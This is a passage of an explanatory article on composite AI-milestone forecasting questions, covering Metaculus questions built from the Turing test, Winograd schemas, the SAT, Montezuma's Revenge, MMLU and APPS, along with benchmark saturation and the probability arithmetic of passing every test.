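# Forecasting AI milestones with questions built from several benchmarks

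## What a composite forecasting question is

A composite forecasting question is a question about the future whose answer depends on the results of several tests. Forecasters use these questions to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone that no single test captures, such as the first "general" AI system. They choose a set of tests, called component tests, and ask when one system will pass them all. The best-known example opened on the website Metaculus in January 2020 and combines four tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

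### How a forecasting platform works

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a site that collects many people's probabilities for the same future event, combines them, and scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. People enter their probabilities directly, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. GJ Open, another site, uses a similar scheme, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. In prediction markets, participants instead use real or virtual money to buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

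The core of any question is its resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine its outcome. The resolution is the official ruling under those criteria. On Metaculus, the site's administrators normally make this ruling, and if a question's background text conflicts with the criteria, they follow the criteria.

The simplest question has two answers, yes or no, and a forecaster gives one probability, such as 30%. For a question that begins with "when", the forecaster spreads the probability over a range of dates by shaping a curve that is higher where the event seems more likely. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them, and the median is the date with half of the probability on either side. If the range has an open end, the forecaster can also put some probability beyond the last date, which covers both "later than that" and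 "never".

The community prediction is the combined forecast of the platform's users. Metaculus takes the median of each person's latest forecast, giving recent ones more weight, so a few extreme forecasts barely move it. In an example from Metaculus, three people put an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it becomes 50%. For a date question the result is again a probability curve, although people usually quote only its median. In July 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and May 2030.

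A yes-or-no question normally resolves as Yes or No, and a date question as the date on which its conditions were first met. If they aren't met within the question's range, the date question resolves as later than the upper end. A composite question such as "Will one system pass these tests before 2030?" will probably resolve as No if nobody has published a pass by the deadline. If the question instead asks when one system will pass the tests, the lack of a published pass doesn't settle it until the end of its range, which for the 2020 question is the year 2200.

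Metaculus can also resolve a question as ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for example because press reports conflict. It can annul a question that is unclear even though the facts are known, often because something its author assumed has changed. Metaculus lists a vanished source as one cause of ambiguity, but administrators may instead replace the source with a functional equivalent or annul the question. If a source substantially changes its method, they look for figures produced under the old method or from a similar source, and annul the question if they find none. Forecasters usually earn nothing from an invalidated question, and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) argues that this risk discourages some of them from taking part.

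### What can happen to a test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 problems that the AI company OpenAI released in 2024 and describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives a bug report for a real piece of software, along with the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a change. Hidden checks then run on the changed code, and the score is the share of problems on which every check passes. The score measures the model together with its harness, the software around it that supplies inputs, memory and tools.

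A saturated test is one on which the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a measurement. They take the five best scores on a benchmark, s₁ down to s₅, and divide the gap between first and fifth by its standard error, the size of gap that chance could easily produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

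Here m is the square root of the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. For a test with 400 questions, m is 20. If the best system scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93. If the fifth scores 80% instead, the index is 0.11.

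Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high. That count depends on their use of the square root of the number of questions, which they chose so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. Using the plain number of questions instead lowers the index in the 95%-and-93% example from 0.93 to 0.24. When they made that substitution across their data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class. The index also measures only how close together the top scores are, and they can be close together at 40% as well as at 95%. When the top scores are close together far below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation, which a better generation of systems can end.

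People can still run a test after it saturates. Saturation may even be good news if the test was sound and AI can now do the task.

A retired test is one that its organisers have stopped running, replaced or withdrawn. Saturation is only one possible reason; *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven, including leaked answers, wrong labels and tasks that no longer matter. It also distinguishes full retirement from partial retirement, in which someone repairs the faulty items and issues a new version. Some tests have no maintainer left to announce their retirement.

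OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. All the leading models it probed could also reproduce fixes or problem details from memory for some of the tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI has its own page of results, *SWE-bench Verified*, which is based on 484 of the 500 problems and is now labelled "Flawed". A forecasting question tied to OpenAI's own reports would have lost its source that February, but a question that accepted any credible run could still have been resolved.

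An unreported score is a result that somebody could measure but no laboratory or evaluator has published. For example, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement, even though the models were public and the test was working. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every model, and each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

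A test can be in more than one of these conditions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the same set of tasks as nearly saturated, and by May METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An unreported result can badly distort a resolution, as a case outside AI shows. Gil recounts a prediction-market contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. The market resolved the contract negatively, and people who had bet on the launch lost.

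### Three ways to combine tests

A milestone might be based on a law exam, a translation test and a video game, each marked out of 100. If a system scores 95, 88 and 60, whether it has reached the milestone depends on the rule for combining the results.

- Pass every test: with a pass mark of 80 on each, the question stays open, because the system has failed the game. It resolves when a single system reaches 80 on all three.
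- Pass k of n tests: with k set at 2, the same system settles the question at once, because the law exam and the translation test are enough. With k set at 3, the rule becomes identical to passing every test.
- Reach a threshold on a weighted index, a single number made by combining the scores: with equal weights the system's index is 81, which clears a threshold of 80. If the game carries half of the weight and the other two tests a quarter each, the index is 75.75 and the system falls short.

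The first rule makes a pass-every-test question, in which a high score on one test can't make up for failing another. A system that does brilliantly on the law exam still fails if it can't play the game. A weighted index lets high scores offset much of the effect of low ones, but how much depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose and defend.

The rules also respond differently when something happens to a component test. Suppose that it happens to the game:

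| Condition of the game test | Pass every test | Pass 2 of 3 | Weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | Leading systems pass it, and the other two tests decide | One more pass is enough | The game adds nearly the same amount to every leading system's total |
| Retired before any system passes | Nobody can meet the condition without a substitute | A system now needs both remaining tests | Somebody must find a substitute or redistribute the weight |
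| Score unreported | The question waits, even if a system could already pass | The question can resolve on the other two | There is no total until somebody measures or estimates the score |

For a question that requires passing every test, saturation often means that systems have met one of the conditions. It is harmless unless the pass mark is higher than a faulty test allows. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so a system that reached 90% would have to solve some problems with defective checks or descriptions. That is easier if the system saw the published fixes in training. Retirement of a test or a lack of reported scores can each keep the whole question from resolving yes.

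### Why question writers combine tests

There is no agreed measure of general ability. The original text of Metaculus' 2020 question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to define precisely and uses established benchmarks instead. The guide *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings to forecast.

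A question built on such a term also fails the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* take from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to tell whether its criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because people could watch the same future and still disagree about the answer. Metaculus suggests replacing it with a series of exact questions, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's rankings of national output.

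A composite question combines the exact conditions into one question with a single resolution. This isn't obviously an improvement, because separate questions show when each ability is expected to arrive, and Gil recommends forecasts on a range of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the thing one cares about. But many separate questions would divide forecasters' limited attention, and only a composite produces a single date for the milestone.

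The other reason is that a specialised program can pass a single test. Someone could write software that scores 100 on the imaginary video game but can't read a sentence. The law exam and the translation test rule out such a program if the same system has to pass all three. An engineer could still combine three specialised programs. The 2020 question excludes this by requiring a "unified" system, one that isn't merely a set of sub-systems built for the separate tests.

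It is less clear how much protection each extra test gives. Epoch AI reports in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem to have little in common. One explanation is an underlying general ability, in which case a handful of varied tests is a reasonable way to measure it. Another is that AI companies work on many subjects at once and improve each of them separately. Either way, tests whose scores rise together add less information than independent tests would, so the most useful component test may well be the one least correlated with the others.

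The drawback of this precision is that the question can be resolved only while people can still run its tests and score them. The maker of SWE-bench Verified rejected it 18 months after its release. The oldest benchmark that Akhtar and colleagues studied was 114 months old, while the range of the 2020 question runs for 180 months. Metaculus asks question writers to include fall-back criteria in case a source stops publishing. It also turns away most questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so they can look up a score but will rarely run the tests themselves.

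That leaves the work to outsiders, who may have no reason to do it. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about when a program with no hand-written knowledge of Angry Birds would play it better than any human. There was a yearly competition, but few people took an active interest, and the results had declined over the years. A forecast of the date therefore depended almost entirely on whether anyone with enough money and skill would decide to work on the game, and hardly at all on how difficult it was for AI. With a pass-every-test question, there is a risk for each test that no one will work on it.

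## January 2020: four tests joined in one question

The 2020 Metaculus question, number 3479 on the site, opened on 18 January. It resolves on the date when a single AI system can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a program and a person and try to tell which is which
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of the common sense that people use to understand pronouns
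- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms with less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus first described the four tests as things that a typical college-educated person could easily do. That is a slight overstatement, since by definition about three quarters of students miss the required exam score. But none of the tests requires expert knowledge, and the question's author thought the set was "arguably" a somewhat lower bar than another Metaculus question, about machines matching people in an adversarial test.

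### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. This test has many versions, some far easier than others. The 2020 question requires a system that can "reliably" pass the kind of test that would win it the Loebner Silver Prize.

The American businessman Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner contest in 1990. Every year the most human-like program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The first program to fool half the judges in a text conversation would win a silver medal and $25,000, as the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported. The gold medal and $100,000 were for a program that could also handle sound and images, but no program ever won silver or gold.

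*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes how the finals worked up to 2018. Four judges, four programs and four people took part in four rounds. In each round, each judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person, so every program faced 100 minutes of questioning. Programs qualified by answering 20 set questions. The 2007 screening questions included "What is a hammer for?" and "Which is faster, a train or a plane?" A programmer can prepare for questions like these, but in the final the judges could ask anything and follow up on a weak reply.

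The essay describes this as the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can aim every later question at it. The clause therefore excludes chatbots that can only fool judges with tricks for a few minutes. In 2008, when conversations lasted five minutes, a program called Elbot fooled 3 of the 12 judges. Mitsuku, which won the bronze medal in 2018 under the longer format, was not close to winning silver.

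A very capable system can also fail by seeming too capable. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, pointed out that someone who gave the exact population of Norway wouldn't sound very human. Some forecasters add that a commercial chatbot reveals that it is a machine when it refuses a dangerous request. So somebody probably has to build or adapt a system to impersonate a human, even if existing models are intelligent enough.

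The word "reliably" matters because chance plays a large part when there are only four judges. Suppose each judge must say which of two partners is human. A judge who can't tell will be wrong half the time, so a perfect imitation has an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four and winning the medal. A program that fools a judge only one time in four would still win 26% of the time. One contest is therefore weak evidence either way, but the question specifies neither a success rate nor a number of contests.

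The organisers held the last Loebner Prize contest in September 2019, before the question opened. Members of the public chatted with the programs, with no human competitors for comparison. Because the clause requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, someone else can stage one, but that leaves open who should judge it. Past Loebner judges had ranged from computer science professors to the television presenter James May. Metaculus administrators later partly settled this by reading the clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, on the grounds that judges in past contests had put Winograd questions to the programs.

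### The Winograd test

The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell who "they" are.

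In 2012, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test made of such pairs. He objected that a Turing test forces a program to invent a false identity, and that jokes and clever asides can pass for conversation without reasoning. A Winograd question needs no judge. It has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, while people score between 92% and 96%.

Good questions are hard to write. In Levesque's example of a bad one, women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic, and the task is to say what "they" refers to. A program can answer without understanding the sentence, because "pregnant" is associated with women and "carcinogenic" with pills.

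The software company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 for a program that scored above 90%. Four teams entered in 2016, and the best score was 58%. The organisers cancelled the 2018 contest for lack of entrants. Anthony, in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, had asked Metaculus users whether the contest would bring significant progress. The 72 forecasters put the probability at 33%, and the question resolved as ambiguous, apparently because of the cancellation.

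Anthony also wrote the 2020 question. Under its Winograd clause, any "robust" version of the test counts if people score 90% or more on it, whereas the earlier clause depended on a contest. The clause gives the example of WinoGrande, a 2019 collection of about 44,000 problems designed to be harder for AI. WinoGrande uses blanks instead of pronouns, so the example above would end "because the ___ feared violence", with the councilmen and the demonstrators as the two choices.

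The word "robust" probably reflects a 2019 result, in which researchers reached 90.1% on the original test's 273 questions by giving a language model extra training on similar problems. The new clause was meant to exclude a system that had only learned the quirks of a small public set. It also means the condition doesn't depend on one particular dataset surviving. But the text has no definition of "robust" beyond the human score, so two people could disagree about whether a given dataset qualifies.

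### The mathematics exam

The SAT's mathematics section covers school algebra, geometry and data interpretation, with scores from 200 to 800. The pass mark is the 75th percentile among that year's students, which was 600 in 2016 according to the question. A system must take the full section of a standard exam from about 2015 to 2020.

It must also work from nothing but images of the pages, so a program that can solve equations but can't read an exam paper would fail. A typical problem might show a line on a grid and ask for its equation. The image requirement prevents a person from doing part of the work by typing out the problem and describing the graph, and the word "full" prevents developers from leaving out the problems with diagrams.

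The original clause also required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems were allowed if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams. The aim was presumably to exclude a system that had memorised many past papers, but allow one that had learned mathematics more generally and practised on a few papers, as a student might.

### Montezuma's Revenge

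Parker Brothers published Montezuma's Revenge in 1984. The player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of ladders, ropes, traps and locked doors.

The game became a standard problem for AI because its rewards are rare. A typical game-learning program of the mid-2010s was the deep Q-network, which takes in the screen image and estimates how many points each move will eventually bring. At first its estimates are useless and it moves mostly at random. When it scores, it raises its estimates for the moves that came before. This works well in games where random moves soon score points. But in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross the room, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. Until then, the program can't learn from the score which moves are good.

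For example, if the first reward required 12 correct choices in a row and a random move were right one time in four, the program would succeed by chance about once in 4¹² attempts, or once in 17 million. Planning would help, because a player who sees a key and a locked door can guess what to do. AI Impacts' *Atari early* says that Frostbite, another Atari game, also requires planning towards sub-goals, and that such games caused problems for deep Q-networks.

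The clause limits how a system may play. The system must use "just visual inputs and standard controls", which rules out a program that reads the explorer's position from the console's memory. It must explore all 24 rooms, so a few lucky finds aren't enough. It must also learn from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The word "equivalent" is needed because a computer can run the game much faster than a console can, and run many copies at once. A thousand copies that play for six minutes each use up the whole allowance. The time limit excludes learning by sheer repetition, which is how programs had made most of their progress on the game by 2020.

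One critic of the question noticed that these limits cover only practice on Montezuma's Revenge itself. Developers could train a system for years on very similar games and then give it 99 hours on this one. The question also has no rule against a system that has read guides to the game.

Forecasters had already considered the game separately. The clause links to a closely related question, apparently Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with 90 forecasters and an estimate of June 2019. Competence at the game seemed close well before the composite question opened, although the 100-hour limit may make the newer condition harder. One forecaster still thought the composite question would be far from AGI without the game. The game is the only one of the four tests in which a system has to act in a changing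 environment and deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

### One system for all four

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. It should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or a Winograd question, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. The author added that this isn't really meant as a further test of introspection.

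If a company connected a chatbot to a separate program that plays Montezuma's Revenge, the combination should fail, because a specialised sub-system would be playing the game. It should fail even if the chatbot described the game as it went along, which looks like the behaviour in the clause.

The case of a single neural network is less clear. Developers could train one large language model specifically for the Winograd problems, the exam and the game. A critic of the question argued that this would count as unified, because nobody could separate a "Montezuma part" from the rest of the network. The model could also describe its play, accurately or not. The critic concluded that a system could meet every condition without being good at anything else. A defender replied that the clause requires a system "applicable to many problems", and that one system with such different abilities would have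 to be fairly general.

### Who decides

A direct demonstration of a system meeting all the conditions can settle the question. So can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet them. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts, chosen by the author "in good faith", decide by majority vote.

The question is easier to resolve than its list of tests suggests, because a credible statement from the developers that their system would succeed is enough. Nobody has to revive the Loebner contest or play the game in public.

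It also gives the companies a good deal of influence, since the text doesn't specify how much evidence a credible statement needs. The panel checks this influence, although the author holds one of its three votes and picks the other two members.

The resolution date is the first date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the panel rules later. If a company describes a system in March and the panel accepts it in September, the question resolves as March. The wording is ambiguous if the March report covered only three of the tests and the fourth result came out in June, because either report could count as describing "its capabilities".

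### How the text changed

Stored copies of the question show two important edits to its title. The question originally asked when the first "Artificial General Intelligence" system would be "devised, tested, and publicly known of". In the later title, "weakly general AI" replaces "Artificial General Intelligence", and "publicly announced" replaces "publicly known of". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the later title in a copy from March 2023, but the new name was in use by 19 April 2022, when the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quoted the writer Scott Alexander using it. Metaculus had opened a harder question about general AI in the meantime, so the new title may have served to distinguish the two.

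The author's remarks on the difficulty of defining AGI also disappeared, and the text now defined an "AI system" instead of "an artificial general intelligence". The four conditions that determine the resolution stayed the same, so the new title gave a careful forecaster no reason to change a forecast.

It is unclear how many forecasters were that careful. Several people have complained that others quote the date as a forecast of human-level AI, or forecast their own idea of AGI without reading the conditions. The tests are all fairly short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to do most office jobs. The new title reduced this confusion but did not end it, since the April 2022 blog post jokingly treats the forecast as the date of the apocalypse.

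The second edit removed the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The limit appears in the March 2023 copy, and people discussing the question in 2024 were still citing it, but it is missing from a copy captured in February 2026. The deletion therefore probably happened between 2024 and early 2026.

Any system that met the old conditions also meets the new ones, so the deletion can only make a pass by a given date more likely. How much a forecast should rise depends on how seriously the forecaster took the limit. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that a system would meet all the other conditions by 2030, but only a 25% chance that such a system would also respect the limit, should have forecast 20% under the old text and 80% under the new text. One who had ignored the limit would have forecast 80% both times. The community prediction combined both kinds of forecaster,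 so a change in it after the edit would be hard to interpret.

The limit was also difficult to check. Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, which very likely contain more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a full list of the texts. An outsider who showed that a model passed the exam therefore couldn't show what it had been trained on. Without the limit, showing that the model passed is enough for this part of the question.

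One user had suggested a different solution, testing a model on an exam written after its training ended. That would show that the model hadn't memorised the answers, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule about how many exams were in the training data. Another user replied that it would be very upsetting to lose a forecast because Metaculus had relaxed the rule. The exam also has to date from about 2015 to 2020, before any current model was trained. Under the new text, a system can pass with an exam whose questions and answers it has already seen.

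## 2020 to 2022: harder composites and the arithmetic of passing every test

On 23 August 2020, seven months after the first composite question, Metaculus opened a harder one, number 5121. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also requires a single unified system to pass four tests, and the same kinds of evidence can settle it. An older version of the text survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market that uses play money. The system has to:

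- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send each other text, images and audio files
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- average at least 90% on a large set of expert exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the "interview-level" problems in a set of programming exercises at the first attempt

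Unlike the January tests, these aren't meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The text states only that "at least some humans" can complete each one. Probably no single person knows enough subjects to meet the exam condition.

In the Turing test, the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions and try to identify the machine. The test lasts two hours, far longer than the 25 minutes each Loebner judge had, and a judge can send a photograph or a recording and ask about it. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed, so a lucky pass could count.

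Of the eight tests in the two questions, only the model car needs a robot. One demonstration is enough here too, but a company that makes only software can't provide it alone.

The exam questions come from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. The programming exercises come from APPS, a benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. An APPS solution counts only if it passes every test, and the system can't submit several programs and keep the best one. These conditions can't all date from August 2020, because MMLU came out that September and APPS in 2021, so some people must have started forecasting before the text took this form.

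The Metaculus question had changed again by February 2026. A copy of the page from that month no longer requires at least 75% in each subject, only a 90% average, so high scores in some subjects can now make up for low scores in others.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar list in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. They spent four months making forecasts, explaining them and revising them in teams, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

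The tournament's question about "advanced AI" took the Turing test, the expert questions and the programming problems from 5121. It left out the model car and added the January question's condition on learning Montezuma's Revenge. These were the final forecasts, as of 31 October 2022:

| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
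| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

On the same day, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the January question and 2040 for question 5121. Hadshar ranks the tournament's question between those two in difficulty. If that is right, a group with consistent views should have dated it between the other two. All three tournament groups chose a date later than both Metaculus medians, so the gap is probably due more to who was forecasting than to differences between the tests.

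The ranking is a judgement, though. If all of one composite question's tests are also in a second question, the first can't resolve later than the second. But some of the tournament's tests aren't in 5121, so a system could in principle build the car that 5121 requires and still fail to learn Montezuma's Revenge, as the tournament requires.

The teams' written arguments, which Hadshar also collects, were mostly about AI progress in general. One team thought that a system might meet the Turing test condition within a decade if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The team also recorded the opposing view that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together, reducing the standard deviation of their median dates by 38% during the tournament. Among the AI experts it rose by 35%, but there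 were only nine of them, so one person's change of mind could account for much of the increase.

The participants were too pessimistic about at least one of the component tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a separate forecast of MMLU scores, superforecasters gave a probability of only 7.2% to the result that language models later achieved, and AI experts gave it 25%. The 2060 date could still be right for the whole list, because even an error of decades on one test doesn't change the composite's date if another test takes longer.

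### The last test sets the date

A pass-every-test milestone arrives when the last of its tests falls. If systems pass the four tests in 2024, 2026, 2027 and 2034, the milestone arrives in 2034, and it would still arrive in 2034 if the first three had all fallen in 2024. In symbols, with T₁ to Tₙ as the dates of the n tests:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

To find the probability of reaching the milestone by a certain year, a forecaster can start with the probability of passing each test by then, p₁ to pₙ. If the tests are independent, meaning that a pass on one wouldn't change the forecast for any other, the probability P of passing them all is the product:

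P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the forecaster doesn't know how the tests depend on one another, P can lie anywhere between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and imagine 100 equally likely futures. Systems fail to pass the first test in 5 of them, the second in 10, the third in 10 and the fourth in 50. If these failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the 50 futures where systems fail the fourth test. Systems pass every test in the other 50, so P is 0.5, the smallest of the four probabilities. If the failures don't overlap at all, they occupy 5 + 10 + 10 + 50 = 75 futures, and P is 0.25. If the four results are independent, P is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.38.

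The true probability that AI will pass every test is probably higher than the product of the individual probabilities in most cases, because more computing power or a better training method would help with several tests at once. Suppose that AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and that each of four tests has a 90% chance of being passed by 2030 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each test then has a 50% chance overall. The chance of passing all four is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, which is 33%. Multiplying the four 50% figures would give 6%.

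Dependence can also make P lower than the product. For example, if companies have a fixed budget and have to choose between robots and chatbots, success at one makes success at the other less likely.

A forecaster can allow for dependence by starting with the probability of passing the hardest test, then multiplying by the chance of passing each other test given that the system has passed the earlier ones. In the example, the hardest test has a probability of 0.5. If a system that could pass it would very probably pass the others, with conditional probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96, then P is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.96, or 0.46.

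### Medians and the least likely test

The medians of the separate tests are a poor guide to the median of the composite. If four independent tests each have a median of 2030, the chance that systems will have passed all of them by 2030 is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. The chance of passing all four reaches 50% only when the chance of passing each one reaches about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If a forecaster gives each test an 84% chance of being passed by 2036, the median for the composite is 2036, six years after the median for each test.

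When one test is much less likely to be passed than the others, the forecast depends mostly on that test. In the example with 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, making the easiest test certain raises the product only from 0.38 to 0.41, while raising the hardest from 0.5 to 0.6 takes it to 0.46. The product can't exceed the probability of passing the hardest test, so even certainty about the other three would bring the forecast only to 0.5. A forecaster with limited time for question 5121 should probably spend most of it on the Turing test and the model car.

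Many easy conditions can be hard to meet together. The 75% minimum in question 5121 required a system to pass all 57 subjects in a single component. If a system had a 99% chance of reaching 75% in each subject and the subjects were independent, its chance of reaching it in all of them would be 0.99⁵⁷, or 56%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 43% to 99%. Results in different subjects tend to rise together, so the real figure was probably well above 56%, but one subject with faulty questions could have blocked the whole milestone until the minimum was removed.

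### Why one system makes it harder

These calculations count a test as passed once any system passes it. Both Metaculus questions and the tournament's question require a single system to pass every test, which can only delay the milestone.

For example, one company's chatbot might pass the Turing test in 2027 and another company's robot might build the car in 2029, while the first system that can do both appears in 2032. A forecaster who looked only at the separate tests would predict 2029, but the question would resolve as 2032. It can't resolve before the last of the separate dates, because a system that passes all the tests also passes each of them.

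Suppose there is a 38% chance that each of the four tests will have been passed by some system by 2030 and, if so, a 70% chance that one system can pass all four by itself. The forecaster multiplies the two to get a probability of 27% for the composite. The second probability should be lowest where specialised systems lead on some of the tests, as they may in robotics, and close to 1 if companies put all their best methods into one general model.

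### A check against real forecasts

Metaculus also has separate questions on some of these abilities, so it is possible to compare the parts with the whole. In February 2025 the median for 5121 was April 2030. The separate medians were all earlier:

- December 2028 in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*
- March 2027 in Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* coding problems
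- August 2025 in Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), which concerns MMLU

The forecasts are consistent with the upper limit, since the composite's date is later than that of each part. But the composite's probability seems higher than it would be if the tests were independent. The forecast probability of success by April 2030 was between 50% and 75%, perhaps 60%, for the Turing test and about 75% for the programming test. Multiplying 60% by 75% gives 45%, before any allowance for the exam questions, the model car or the need for one system to pass every test, yet the composite stood at 50%.

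Forecasters may have expected the same advances to deliver all of the abilities, or they may have overestimated the chance of the combination. The questions also don't match exactly, because the separate programming question has a lower pass mark than question 5121 but harder problems. The groups of forecasters differed too, with 1,499 people forecasting the composite, 171 the Turing test and 138 the programming problems. The comparison shows no gross contradiction, but we can't tell from it whether forecasters judged the dependence between the abilities well or were moderately biased.

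### How people judge combined events

Psychologists have found such a bias in simpler settings. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. People overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give an example from this work. In one gamble, a player draws one marble from a bag in which half are red, and wins if it is red. In the other, nine tenths of the marbles are red, but the player has to draw a red one seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48%, against 50% for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting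 from the probability of one event, here 90%, and not adjusting it far enough.

A forecaster could make the same mistake with a composite question by noticing that most of the tests look easy and giving the whole question a probability close to that of passing an easy test. The forecast date would then be too early.

The marble experiment, however, has an exact answer because the draws are independent. Nobody knows how strongly results on different AI tests depend on one another. If a forecaster gives the four probabilities in the earlier example and puts the composite at 0.45, that is above their product but may be right. Only a figure above 0.5 or below 0.25 is certainly a mistake. The experiment also shows the direction of the bias but not its size, since we learn only that people preferred a 48% chance to a 50% one.

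*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) came closer to the forecaster's situation by including unique events as well as repeated ones, with and without causal links between them. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations. If so, there is no standard correction to apply to a composite forecast.

### All tasks and all occupations

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

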